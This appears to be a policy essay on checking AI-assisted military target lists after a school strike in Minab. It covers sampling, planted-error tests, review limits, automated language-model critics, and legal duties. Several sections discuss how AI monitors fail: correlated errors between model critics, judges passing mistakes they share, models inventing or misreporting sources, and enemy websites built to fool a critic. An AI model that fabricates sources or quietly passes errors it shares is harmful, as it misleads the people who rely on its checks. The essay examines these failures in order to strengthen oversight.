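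A team could also sample targets after forces have struck them. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Investigating 100 struck targets, chosen at random, would come too late for the people at those sites, but it would show how often the entries had been wrong and which kinds went wrong most, without depending on which strikes journalists covered. Whether sampling would satisfy an attacker's legal duty to verify targets is a separate question.

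### Choosing the riskiest entries

Reviewers who pick entries at random spend most of their time on ones that are probably right. A radar that was transmitting yesterday needs less attention than a warehouse that nobody has photographed for five years. The known mistakes suggest three warning signs: old imagery, reliance on one source, and civilian sites nearby.

Finding entries with these signs should not take long. Supporters of systems like Maven have told Manson that the software tags every piece of data so that others can trace it later. If the tags include the date of the original observation, staff could quickly sort the whole list by age. If they show only when somebody last edited the record, sorting would put some of the most outdated entries at the bottom of the list.

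Reviewing entries with warning signs could catch more errors than reviewing the same number at random, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose a list of 13,000 contains 130 wrong entries, and 1,300 entries have warning signs, including 78 of the wrong ones. If reviewers recognise 70 per cent of the errors they see, they will catch about 55. In a random sample of 1,300, they would catch about nine. At four hours per entry, either review would take 5,200 hours, a tenth of the time needed for the full list.

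Reviewers could start with industrial targets, because factories and warehouses are more likely than missile batteries to change hands, employ civilians or stand on ordinary streets. In Iran, US forces struck more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, according to a White House count reported by Klare. Spending four hours on each industrial target would take 5,800 hours, or a little over seven weeks for 20 people.

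The Minab school would probably have ranked high on a list sorted by these signs. The clinic that the database still lists as a barracks might not, because somebody could have copied its old record into a new report last month and made the information look recent. A team that uses these signs to choose which entries to review will miss errors like this one.

Too many entries may also show warning signs. Before the war with Iran, many lower-priority records were years out of date. If the rule sends half the list for review, it does little to reduce the work, and the team would have to rank the entries, for example by putting those with two warning signs ahead of those with one.

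Staff might also start to assume that somebody has cleared any entry without warning signs. In the example, 52 wrong entries would remain among the 11,700 that nobody reviewed. A sensible precaution is to reserve some of the team's hours, perhaps a fifth, for checking a random sample of those entries. If the team checks 300 and finds three errors, the whole group probably contains more than 100, and the warning signs need revising.

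### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Neither method shows how good the reviewers are. Airports measure this in their screeners with software that inserts images of guns and bombs into X-rays of real luggage, records whether the screener notices, and then tells the screener that the object was not real.

A command could do the same by mixing false entries into the list that its red team reviews. The main American proposals for checking targets, from the Pentagon's 2022 plan to the bills of 2026, do not appear to include this, and it is unclear whether any armed force has tried it.

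If the red team catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its miss rate on them is 20 per cent, although with so few entries the true rate could be from about 10 to 34 per cent. The command can use this rate to estimate how many genuine errors remain on the list. If the team also found 40 genuine errors in a full review, and caught 80 per cent of those too, the list originally had about 50 and about ten remain.

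That estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. People who invent errors tend to think of obvious ones, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks. Copying past mistakes would be better, such as a phone whose owner had given it to his brother, a position worked out from outdated maps, or a military building that had become a school. Even then, the estimate wouldn't cover kinds of error that nobody has discovered yet.

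The test should also include entries that the command has recently confirmed by independent means. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

Planting errors in target lists may help reviewers as well as test them, because they encounter errors more often and get some of the feedback they seldom get in a war. It may also lead them to raise more false alarms.

If a planted entry that falsely describes a real clinic as a barracks reached the operational system, somebody could attack the clinic and kill the people in it. The test should therefore use a separate copy of the list, and somebody outside the red team should keep a record of every planted entry. Reviewers' decisions could then pass back to the real list only for entries that were already on it. With these precautions, the test seems reasonable for a list that staff review months before a war. For dynamic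 targets, where a decision can lead to a strike within minutes, the risk is too great, and the command should test reviewers in exercises instead.

### Slowing the list to the speed of review

A command could also strike no more planned targets than its red team can examine. The software could still propose any number of targets, but each would count as "not ready" until somebody had challenged it and recorded a finding. This is the only way to ensure that somebody reviews every planned target before a strike without reviewing everything the software proposes.

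A limit ensures that a review takes place, but reviewers under pressure could still meet any daily quota by spending less time on each entry. The command would have to set a minimum standard of review first and calculate the limit from that. With ten reviewers and half an hour per target, the limit would be 240 targets a day, and it would drop to 30 if the standard rose to four hours per target.

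The main argument against a limit is that the enemy doesn't have one. Kraus reports that General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it began using Maven for Ukraine, told Manson that "your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this". This argument is strong when a delay puts people in danger. An Air Force officer writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that AI cut the time needed to get intelligence to an aircraft's cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which made crews safer. Nobody should slow that down for review by a lawyer or a red team, and a launcher preparing to fire is a similar case.

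But the same argument is much weaker for a warehouse, which will still be there next week. A limit on planned targets alone would exclude dynamic targets, which were nearly a third of those struck in Iran. At the average pace, ten reviewers could have given half an hour to each planned target, so the limit would have caused delays mainly on the busiest days. Those delays could have led to aircrew deaths if they postponed attacks on air defences, but probably not if they postponed attacks on factories.

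The course of the war gives some reason to doubt that speed was worth so much. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was reporting that US forces had hit most of the targets in a two-week campaign around the Strait of Hormuz, but the war was still going on in November. This suggests that the supply of worthwhile targets limited what the strikes could achieve, a limit that software could not have removed by listing targets faster. It doesn't prove that a slower campaign would have gone as well.

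A red team also has reason to examine what happens when good targets run out. According to Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), Cooper recommended stopping the strikes. The Israeli officer who used Lavender said that when the army ran short of names, it instead attacked people with lower scores. A daily limit would discourage this, because each weak nomination would take review time from a stronger one. But the limit wouldn't prevent it, since an army short of strong nominations has review time to spare.

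Exempting urgent targets also gives staff a reason to call more targets urgent. A planner with a target, such as a warehouse, stuck in the queue could hold it back and then assign it to a pilot already in the air, which would make it a dynamic strike under Hegseth's definition. To guard against this, the command could exempt a target only if waiting would let it escape or endanger somebody, and the red team could later check a random sample of the targets that skipped the queue.

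## Can software do the attacking?

Software could do much of the searching for errors and may be the only way to question every entry on a very long target list. On plausible figures, an automated critic, a program that looks for reasons why an entry is wrong, would cut the number of entries people have to review by almost nine-tenths. Palantir already sells tools that do part of this job, but no test results for them appear to be public. A harder problem is that a critic using the same databases as the list will tend to miss the same errors.

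### What Palantir offered before Minab

Before the strike on the school, Palantir's best-documented tool of this kind was the Collateral Concern Check. Arnav Jagasia, an engineer on the company's privacy and civil liberties team, described it to Air & Space Forces Magazine as a radial search. The software lists the schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites within a set distance of a proposed target. It always searches the no-strike list. The customer chooses any other data sets, the distance, and how many times to run the search before a strike.

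The protection therefore depends heavily on which data the search includes. If Central Command had included an ordinary online map, the search would have returned a school at the target's coordinates in Minab. With only the outdated no-strike list, it might have returned nothing. It is unclear which data the command had chosen, or whether anyone ran the check on this building.

The search distance matters too. Suppose a town has ten protected sites per square kilometre, scattered at random. A search out to 300 metres would find at least one site near 94 per cent of targets, so staff would learn almost nothing from a match about whether the target itself was civilian. A search out to 50 metres would find one near only about 8 per cent of targets, so a match would be a good reason to look again. The wide search helps staff estimate harm to bystanders and the narrow one is more useful to a red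 team, so a command could run both.

Palantir's engineers acknowledged that the no-strike list can be out of date and suggested adding phone locations, recent photographs and videos from social media, and material from aid groups. Much of this arrives as PDFs, pictures and posts, which staff can't read fast enough. The company's Target Workbench, an application for managing targets, has optional AI that scans this material for signs of civilians. An officer confirms or rejects each finding, and later checks can include the confirmed ones.

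Palantir's brochure *Target Workbench* (2023) also advertises warnings about "the decay time of intelligence". Such a warning would help only if it used the date when somebody last observed the target, not the date of the last edit. The brochure gives no figures on how often the warnings are right, and its small print says that actual results may vary.

Deptula, the retired general, told the magazine that he embraces tools like these but wouldn't use them in a war with China. He expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day in such a war, many of them far from civilians. His argument is fair for a buried command centre but less convincing for a factory or a warehouse. A very long list is also a reason to automate the search for errors, since people couldn't do it all themselves.

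### What Palantir has added since

After Minab, Palantir reportedly added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for facts that would disqualify the target. If they work as described, they are much closer to adversarial review than a radial search is, because they test whether the target is what its entry describes.

The company now has commercial and political reasons to promote this work. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (November 2026) links the company's focus on civilian protection to the challenge it faces in a divided Washington. These motives don't make the functions bad, but they are a reason to want evidence from somebody other than the seller.

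A useful test would measure the software's miss rate and false-alarm rate on several hundred entries whose status has been independently verified. A demonstration in which the software finds one school doesn't measure either rate.

Palantir's public statements have mostly been about speed. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, discussed targeting on CBS's *Face the Nation* on 11 October 2026 (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). According to Stan's *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (2026), Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. He denied that AI picks the targets and described targeting as a process.

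Assuming 40-hour weeks, the old method would have taken four hours of work per strike. The new one takes about 14 seconds, less time than the Israeli officer said he spent on each name from Lavender. Sankar's figures are claims and may cover only part of the planning. But nobody can examine the evidence for a target in 14 seconds. If the figures are right, either somebody checked the targets beforehand or the software's own checks are the main safeguard against a mistaken strike.

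### What else software could look for

Researchers proposed more specific checks four years before Minab. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) drew on several thousand incidents in which military operations had harmed civilians to look for causes of harm that existing AI techniques might catch. They wrote their report, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy.

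One proposed tool would compare the image used for a collateral damage estimate with a newer one and report any differences, such as extra vehicles beside a building. A second would watch for people who enter the area while the operators are concentrating on the target. A third would warn operators when the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one they had been following, which can happen when two similar cars pass each other. The last would search images for a red cross, a red crescent or another protective symbol. Australia's armed forces have tested symbol recognition in field experiments, and Lewis and Ilachinski report that it proved useful.

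These checks would cover different errors. Comparing images could have exposed the change at Minab if the software had compared pictures taken far enough apart in time. Two pictures from the same month would both have shown a school. The vehicle check would be most useful in dynamic targeting, where people have little time to question anything. It would not have prevented the 2021 strike in Kabul if the operators had followed the right Corolla throughout and misread what its driver was doing. Lewis and Ilachinski examined that strike and concluded that several AI tools might have helped to avert it, though they said much more work was needed.

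In 2022 they knew of no armed force that was choosing equipment for its value in protecting civilians. The US Air Force tested AI with its dynamic targeting teams in June 2025, but the aim was to give them real-time recommendations, reduce their mental workload and speed up the process. Sankar says that Pentagon staff who build their own AI applications can now choose among models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others. A command could presumably use one of these to build a critic, but it is unclear whether any has.

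### How an automated critic would handle one entry

For the clinic that the target database still lists as a barracks, the critic would first break the entry into claims that could be false: that the coordinates are those of the building in the file, that the building was once a barracks, and that soldiers still use it. To check the last claim, the software would trace each report back to the original observation and find that nobody had seen a soldier there for three years.

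It would then look for evidence from outside the file. It could retrieve the latest satellite image, compare it with older ones, and search local maps, health ministry records and charities' websites in the local language. If it found a charity's page with the clinic's address and a picture from last week showing a queue at the gate, it would write a short case for removing the entry, with a link to each source and the date of each observation.

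The critic should also report evidence against its own case, for example that the charity's page is two years old or that there is still a guard post by the gate. A person would then open the sources and decide whether to remove the entry, keep it or ask for new evidence. If the critic finds nothing, its record should show which sources it searched and which it couldn't reach.

Some precautions would be easy. Language models sometimes invent sources or misreport real ones, so a simple program should confirm that each cited page exists and contains the words quoted from it. Staff should also download maps and websites in advance, because a military computer that looked up a thousand Iranian addresses on a public website the week before a war could reveal the target list.

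An enemy could also try to deceive the critic, for example by publishing a website for a clinic that doesn't exist. The result would usually be some wasted time for the attacker's staff rather than a wrongful strike, because a person would still look at the evidence. But if the trick worked often, commanders might start to ignore the critic's objections, including the correct ones.

The method suits buildings better than people. Air Force Times, citing Reuters, notes that the Minab school had a website and was active on social media. But if a scoring system flags a man because of his phone calls, there may be no public record that explains them. Software could still examine his phone records, but it would need access to the data behind the score.

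A critic would also need to finish before anyone approved the target, and run again if the evidence changed. In an example that Palantir's representatives gave Rozouvan, who writes for the defence publisher Janes, a message goes to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to release the missile. A critic that finished after the message was sent would have very little chance of preventing the strike.

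### How much work would it save?

Suppose 20 entries in a list of 1,000 are wrong. A critic that catches 80 per cent of the wrong entries will flag 16 of them. If it also flags 10 per cent of the 980 correct entries, it will raise 98 false alarms. People would then review 114 entries instead of 1,000, but they would not review the four wrong entries that the critic missed.

At half an hour per entry, the reviewers' work would fall from 500 hours to 57. One in seven flagged entries would be wrong, compared with one in 50 on the original list. Reviewers should also find it easier to stay alert when they meet errors seven times as often.

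At Maven's claimed capacity of 5,000 targets a day, the same critic would raise 570 flags a day. Reviewing each flag for half an hour would take 24 people on 12-hour shifts, which looks manageable compared with the 209 needed to review every target for that long. At the average pace of strikes in Iran, about 340 a day, two people could handle the flags.

Changing the critic's settings would shift the balance between missed errors and human review work. The figures below are for the same list of 1,000 entries, with half an hour of review per flag.

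| Critic | Entries flagged | Wrong entries flagged | Wrong entries that pass | Hours of human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, falsely flags 2% | 36 | 16 | 4 | 18 |
| Catches 80%, falsely flags 10% | 114 | 16 | 4 | 57 |
| Catches 95%, falsely flags 30% | 313 | 19 | 1 | 157 |
| No critic, people review everything | 1,000 | Not applicable | Depends on the reviewers | 500 |

A command with several months before a war should probably choose the critic in the third row, which would flag nearly a third of the list but save most of the labour and miss only one error. During a war, the command might have to accept the critic in the second row. Choosing a critic means deciding how many civilian sites to risk to save hours of work, so a commander should make the choice openly and not leave it to whoever sets the software's defaults.

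These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every error the critic flags. If they dismiss a quarter of those errors, another four wrong entries will stay on the list. This could easily happen, because six out of seven flags would be false alarms and reviewers would get used to dismissing them.

### Why two checks may be little better than one

Adding a second critic is an obvious way to catch the remaining errors. Suppose each critic misses 20 per cent of the wrong entries. If their errors are unrelated, the second will miss 20 per cent of what the first missed, so only 4 per cent of the wrong entries will get past both. But if the critics tend to miss the same entries, and the second misses 70 per cent of what the first missed, 14 per cent will get past both.

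On a list of 13,000 entries with 260 errors, that is the difference between about 10 wrong entries and about 36. A staff that multiplied the two miss rates would report about 10 even if the true number were about 36.

The two critics' errors are usually related because some entries are hard for both. Either can easily catch a wrong entry that has a current website and a clear photograph, but an unmarked clinic in a borrowed building that nobody has photographed for years may be nearly impossible for both. The second critic therefore mostly finds errors that the first has already found.

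A command could measure the overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a measure called error consistency, which compares how often two systems are right or wrong together with how often they would be by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A result of 0 means the two systems' errors overlap no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same cases. In the example, both critics catch 74 per cent of the wrong entries and both miss 14 per cent, so they agree on 88 per cent. Two unrelated critics with the same miss rates would agree on 68 per cent. The error consistency is therefore 0.20 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.63. A command would need only a set of known errors and a record of which ones each critic missed to calculate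 this figure.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one data set, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. In another data set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

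Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

The study gives mixed evidence on how much changing suppliers would help. Among the 71 models, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points. Agreement rose by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Among the 349 models, sharing a company and a basic design added about 14 points, while the same increase in accuracy added about 5. So a command that buys its critic from another company may gain some independence, but it could lose much of it by choosing the most accurate model available, as it would naturally want to.

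Goel and colleagues tested something closer to a critic's job. They had nine language models judge, from their own knowledge, whether other models' written answers were right. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for those models' accuracy. One judge marked 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, but that model scored 41 per cent on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

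Kim and colleagues found the same tendency. They explain that a judge marks an error as correct when it would make the same error itself. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated better ones, because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers differed. An automated critic could likewise pass a bad target entry because it makes the same mistake, and flag a good one because it lacks the knowledge behind it.

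Both studies tested models that are now well out of date, and a stronger critic should make fewer mistakes. But both found that better models' mistakes were more alike, so newer models may not solve the problem. They could leave fewer errors on a list but make the remaining ones harder for a second model to find.

These results may not fully carry over to targeting, though. Kim and colleagues' 60 per cent is how often two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer, while the 70 per cent in the example is how often the second critic fails when the first has failed. More importantly, in most of the tests the models answered from their training. A critic that retrieves last week's photograph has information that the system behind the list may not have used. Two copies of the same model given different evidence could be more independent than two different models reading the same file.

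### When every source is out of date

According to Klare, a preliminary Central Command assessment found that US intelligence maps didn't show that the Minab building had become a school. Software critics that used only those maps would have missed the error, even if there had been ten of them from ten different companies.

Suppose that half of the 260 errors on a list of 13,000 come from old records that the military's databases have copied from one another. Critics that search only those databases will leave about 130 wrong entries on the list, however good the models are. One search of an up-to-date public map could catch more of these errors than several more critics would.

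Public sources can share old errors too. A business directory and a charity may both have copied an address from the same map. A language model's training data may include hundreds of old articles that describe a site as a military base and only one recent page about the school there.

Summaries written by other AI tools could also mislead the critic. If one of these tools summarises the barracks record and saves the summary in the target's folder, a critic that runs a week later may treat the summary as a recent report that confirms the entry. To prevent this, the software could label every summary with the date of its oldest essential evidence and exclude it from the count of separate sources.

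### Should Palantir check its own product?

There are good practical reasons for Palantir to build the critic. Maven holds the target folders and already connects to the data behind them, so the company could place a check where officers approve targets. An outside supplier would need access to secret data and Palantir's help to connect its software. A commander who needs a critic this month would probably be better off switching on Palantir's than waiting for a competitor's.

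But Palantir has an interest in how often that function raises an alarm. Air Force Times reports that the Maven contract is worth $1.3 billion, and the company sells the platform partly on its speed. A critic that flagged a third of a target list would slow the platform down, and each correct flag would be evidence of an error earlier in the process. Even without bad faith, engineers who hear complaints about false alarms every day, and rarely hear about clinics the critic missed, will tend to make it less sensitive.

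It is also unclear who is responsible when the software gives no warning. Palantir advertised warnings about ageing intelligence in 2023, but after Minab it denied that it was responsible for finding deficiencies in the intelligence. The two statements are compatible, since a supplier can offer warnings without promising that the software will catch every problem.

The customer's choices make responsibility even less clear. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, told Rozouvan that armed forces can automate targeting as far as they want within the law. They could presumably also narrow the critic's search or turn the critic off. If a clinic then stayed on the target list, Palantir could blame the command's settings while the command blamed the software.

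A reasonable compromise would be to let Palantir build the critic and have somebody else test it. The testers would keep a set of known errors that the company had never seen, run the critic on them after each major update, and report the results to the command and to Congress. Kim and colleagues recommend similar testing for AI judges in general, with each combination of judge and model measured against correct answers instead of assuming that one judge suits all models. This matters particularly for Maven because its users can change the underlying language model, and a critic that worked well with one company's model might miss many more errors with another's.

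Present rules probably would not require such a test. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, considers the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate and warns that the Trump administration may weaken them further. A command could still write the test into its contract.

### When reviewers relax

A software critic could also make the people working with it less careful. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had relied too much on AI before the Minab strike. Staff would have a much better excuse to rely on software that does look for errors, and experiments suggest that people defer most to automation that is nearly always right.

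Adding a critic can therefore leave more errors in a list than having people check every entry. Suppose a list of 1,000 entries contains 20 errors, and reviewers who check them all catch 60 per cent of the errors, leaving eight. The command then introduces a critic, and reviewers check only the entries it flags. With fewer entries to study, they catch 90 per cent of the errors among them. If the critic flags 16 of the 20 errors, reviewers will remove about 14 and leave about six. If it flags only ten, they will remove nine and leave 11, three more than without the critic. On these figures, the critic must flag at least two-thirds of the errors to match the results of a full review.

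A command that doesn't know its critic's miss rate can't tell which side of that line it is on. Until it knows the rate, using the critic in addition to the existing review would be safer, at least for the kinds of targets where errors have occurred before. If people kept checking the unflagged entries as carefully as before, even the weaker critic would reduce the remaining errors from eight to five.

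The display could also help by showing no mark beside an entry that the critic hasn't flagged, or by listing the sources that the software searched. A green tick would encourage an officer to accept the entry without thinking, even though four of the 886 unflagged entries in the main example are wrong.

Another option is to mix the 114 flagged entries with 114 unflagged ones, chosen at random, and hide from reviewers which are which. Reviewers would have to judge every entry on its evidence, because a place in the queue would no longer mean the software had found a problem. The work would double to 114 hours but would still be less than a quarter of a full review. The command would also learn whether the critic was useful. If reviewers removed as many unflagged entries as flagged ones, the critic would be doing no better than picking entries at random. Reviewers would decide without the critic's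 written case, so they should see it before the decision becomes final, in case it contains a photograph or web page they missed.

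## What happens when the team objects?

A command could let its red team advise on a strike, put it on hold, or veto it. For most targets, the best choice is probably a hold that lasts until the commander answers the objection in writing, because advice is easy to ignore and a veto would stop too many valid strikes. Even the power to veto does not always prevent civilian deaths. In 2015, Dutch officers in Qatar could refuse any strike on their country's behalf, and they let through one that killed at least 70 civilians.

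### Advice, hold or veto

If the team can only advise, the commander may strike without replying to its objection. American vetting already works this way, since an agency's vote against a target does not bind the commander. The warnings that commanders bypassed before the Minab strike were not binding either.

Under a hold, nobody may attack the target until the commander or a named deputy has read the objection and written down why the attack should go ahead. Under a veto, the target stays off the list unless the team changes its mind.

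Suppose the database still lists a building as a barracks, but the team reports that it is a clinic and that nobody has seen a soldier there for three years. A commander facing a hold could reply that a drone filmed armed men unloading ammunition there on Tuesday. Citing the database would not be enough, because the team is objecting that the database is out of date.

| Power | If nobody answers the objection | Who decides in the end | How it is likely to fail |
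|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The strike goes ahead | The commander | The commander never reads the objection |
| Hold | The strike waits | The commander, in writing | The staff write stock answers |
| Veto | The strike does not happen | The red team | The command loses valid targets, or the team grows timid |

Commanders have good reasons to resist giving the team a veto. A missile launcher can leave while reviewers argue, and then fire on the commander's own troops. A veto also divides responsibility. The commander has to weigh the value of a target against the risks to civilians and soldiers, while the team studies only whether the entry on the target list is correct. If the team had a veto, commanders could blame it for every target that escaped and for failing to block any strike that ended in disaster. Reviewers who expected that blame might stop objecting in difficult cases.

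A veto would stop more errors than a hold, but it would also block more valid targets. Suppose the team objects to 30 entries and is right about 20 of them. A veto removes all 30, including ten valid targets. Under a hold, the commander might correctly release eight of those ten but also wrongly release two of the 20 bad entries. The hold would then preserve eight valid targets but lead to two wrongful strikes. That might be tolerable if the two were empty warehouses, but not if one was a school. So an objection that a site is a school or hospital should probably go to a more senior commander, as strikes that exceed the limits on civilian harm already do.

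Holds would take up officers' time, though not an impossible amount. US forces struck about 240 planned targets a day in Iran. If a team objected to one in 20, it would raise 12 objections a day, and answering them at 20 minutes each would take four hours. For a launcher about to fire, the commander could answer aloud while somebody records the exchange.

The rules must also cover what happens when a commander doesn't reply to an objection. A hold that lapses after a day lets the commander ignore the objection by waiting, but one that never lapses becomes a veto when the staff is too overloaded to answer. A better rule would send an unanswered objection to the next level of command.

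### The red card

The nearest precedent for a veto is the "red card", which lets a country in a coalition refuse a strike. *Civilian harm mitigation in large-scale combat operations* (Karlshoej-Pedersen, Lewis and Dorsey, 2025) says that NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine described a red card holder as somebody with authority to veto missions under national directives. Later versions of the doctrine dropped the term.

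A country can use a red card to stay out of a strike, but the coalition can ask another member to attack instead, so the people at the target may still be attacked. To protect them, a red team's veto would have to remove the target from the list for everyone.

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The bombs set off a huge store of explosives, which left a crater 11 metres deep and damaged more than 400 buildings. An independent commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager later investigated how this happened.

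The factory was a real military target, so a red team that checked only whether the entry was correct would have cleared it. The mistake was about what was inside the factory and who lived nearby. The Dutch red card holders had already asked to move the attack from 9 p.m. to about midnight, when fewer people would be on the streets. That was a sensible precaution for passers-by, but it did not protect people who slept in the area, including many factory owners who lived on site and displaced families sheltering there.

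The Dutch officers had little basis for refusing the strike. According to Just Security, they had no intelligence of their own, no way to check what the Americans gave them, and no Dutch military lawyer to advise them. The CIA had noted that the factory stood next to a residential neighbourhood, but the Dutch officers never saw that note.

Accounts conflict on what the red card holders considered. Treffers (2020) describes an internal Dutch inquiry in *Airwars learns that another Coalition ally had refused to conduct deadly Hawijah*. The inquiry reported that planners expected more damage than the official estimate showed, but only to buildings in the industrial area, and that the red card holder judged this "not excessive". The two officers who held that role told investigators they had made no additional assessment of the risk from secondary explosions.

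Treffers also reports, citing an unnamed military official, that another ally had refused to carry out the strike. The Sorgdrager commission found no sign of a refusal and thought one implausible, because only the United States and the Netherlands had the small bombs that planners had chosen. An ally may have expressed doubts earlier, when planners were considering larger bombs, but no objection prevented the deaths in Hawija.

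The error behind a Dutch strike in Mosul that September is closer to those a red team would look for. The coalition had identified two villas as an Islamic State headquarters. Treffers describes the evidence as 95 minutes of video, collected over three days, in which no women or children appeared and somebody opened the gate for cars. The villas were the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother. Razzo survived, but his wife, daughter, brother and nephew died. He later explained that the women had stayed indoors because Islamic State made them cover themselves and the temperature was above 40 degrees.

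A red team could have asked how often women would be expected outside an ordinary house in Mosul that month. The Netherlands had begun strengthening its team in Qatar in July, two months before this strike, so adding staff did not by itself ensure that somebody would ask this question.

The Dutch government's response to the commission, *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025), replaces the red card holder with a national authority that must approve every strike. The authority's team will include at least a lawyer and an intelligence specialist and, if partners allow it, will work where the necessary information comes together. This is an improvement because a strike can no longer go ahead merely because nobody objected.

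The new authority could still approve a bad target if it saw only its allies' conclusions. The Dutch government considers some dependence on allied intelligence unavoidable. In an addendum, the commission confirmed its view that the Dutch intelligence position in Iraq had been structurally inadequate, and recommended assessing whether military intelligence is good enough now. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026) reports these findings and maintains that the Hawija strike was lawful.

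### What the law requires

The main treaty on precautions is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

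The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel has not joined it. Both accept that customary law requires them to take precautions. The American Law of War Manual calls for "feasible precautions", a slightly looser phrase than "everything feasible", and counts cancelling or suspending an attack in response to new information as one of them. Deliberately attacking a place known to be civilian is unlawful under either wording.

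The rules on doubt differ more. Under the protocol, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Britain has stated that this applies only if substantial doubt remains after attackers have assessed the available information. For objects, the protocol's presumption covers only places that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. A building long used as a barracks might not qualify until somebody shows that it has become a clinic.

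The American rule may be wider in this respect, because the presumption of protection added to the manual in 2023 covers any person or object. Its weakness is that available information can override it, even an old report of soldiers at a barracks. A red team would therefore have to show why the report is no longer evidence about the building.

The duty to verify may extend to how staff set up their software. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo writes that targeting platforms have functions that flag old data and prompt further checks. Bo argues that if staff had used such a platform at Minab and failed to configure it properly, that failure would have violated the duty to take precautions. Her argument seems right if commanders knew the function existed and could have used it in time.

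### What a written objection changes

Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. The crime of attacking civilians must be committed wilfully, and prosecutors rarely have direct evidence of what a commander was thinking. Bo explains that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness.

Bo applies this to Minab, arguing that the failures were so obvious that the targeting staff could hardly deny having intended the attack or accepted the risk. This claim goes further than the public evidence supports, since that evidence suggests the staff thought they were attacking a military building. Later reports that commanders bypassed general warnings about old data strengthen Bo's case only somewhat.

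Kwik (2025) argues in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* that a commander who could in theory have learned of a risk, but did not in fact know of it, has no criminal intent. The argument concerns commanders who act in good faith and whose software has a fault that testing missed, so it doesn't excuse someone who skips an easy check. But it shows why a written objection matters. Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available when they decided, and the objection becomes part of that information.

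An objection doesn't make the commander guilty if the strike goes wrong. A commander who reads it, obtains a new photograph and explains why the photograph shows a barracks has a strong defense, even if the explanation turns out to be mistaken. But attacking without looking further after reading that a building is a clinic gives prosecutors evidence of recklessness. If the team can only advise, a commander could plausibly claim never to have seen the objection. A hold removes that excuse, because the strike can't go ahead without an answer.

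Prosecution would still be unlikely in most cases. The record would probably matter more to a military investigation, a promotion board or a congressional committee.

Fear of liability could also damage the review. A commander might ask the team to raise doubts informally instead of in writing, and reviewers might object to everything so that nobody could blame them later. The first problem is easier to fix. The system could log each objection when the team submits it and send a copy to an inspector outside the command. To discourage needless objections, the command would have to measure the team's false-alarm rate as well as its miss rate.

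### Can a sample satisfy the duty to verify?

The duty to verify applies to each attack, and reviewing a sample verifies only the entries in it. But the law doesn't require a red team, so if intelligence staff have properly verified every target, a command can lawfully ask a red team to examine one in ten as an additional check.

The legal problem arises when an army checks a sample of the list instead of verifying each target, as the Israeli army reportedly did when it approved Lavender's lists for general use. An error rate for the whole list gives a commander no evidence about whether the man in a particular house is a fighter or has inherited a fighter's phone.

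The army could correctly reply that the law doesn't demand certainty. It could also argue that nobody could spend half an hour on each of 37,000 names during a war, but this point is weaker because officers chose the threshold that made the list so long. They could have set a higher threshold and checked fewer names properly.

A sample can also add to the checks a commander has to make. Suppose it shows that a tenth of the entries with very old records are wrong. A commander who then attacks another building from that group without asking for an available photograph will find it hard to argue that they made every feasible check.

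### What should happen to a finding

Removing an entry from today's list is not enough. If the database still describes the clinic as a barracks, the next planner who searches for barracks will find it again. The agency responsible for the record should correct it, and the command should propose the clinic for the no-strike list. The team should then check that the correction has reached every database planners use.

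The same problem arises with people. If software scores a man highly because of his phone records, it will produce the same score tomorrow unless staff add the team's finding to his file. His contacts may also need new scores, because if the system wrongly treated him as a fighter, it may have raised the scores of his brother, his employer and everyone in his chat group.

The team should also look for other entries that share the mistake. An informant who wrongly described one yard as an arms depot may also be the source for six other entries. The command should treat those six as not ready to strike until somebody has checked them.

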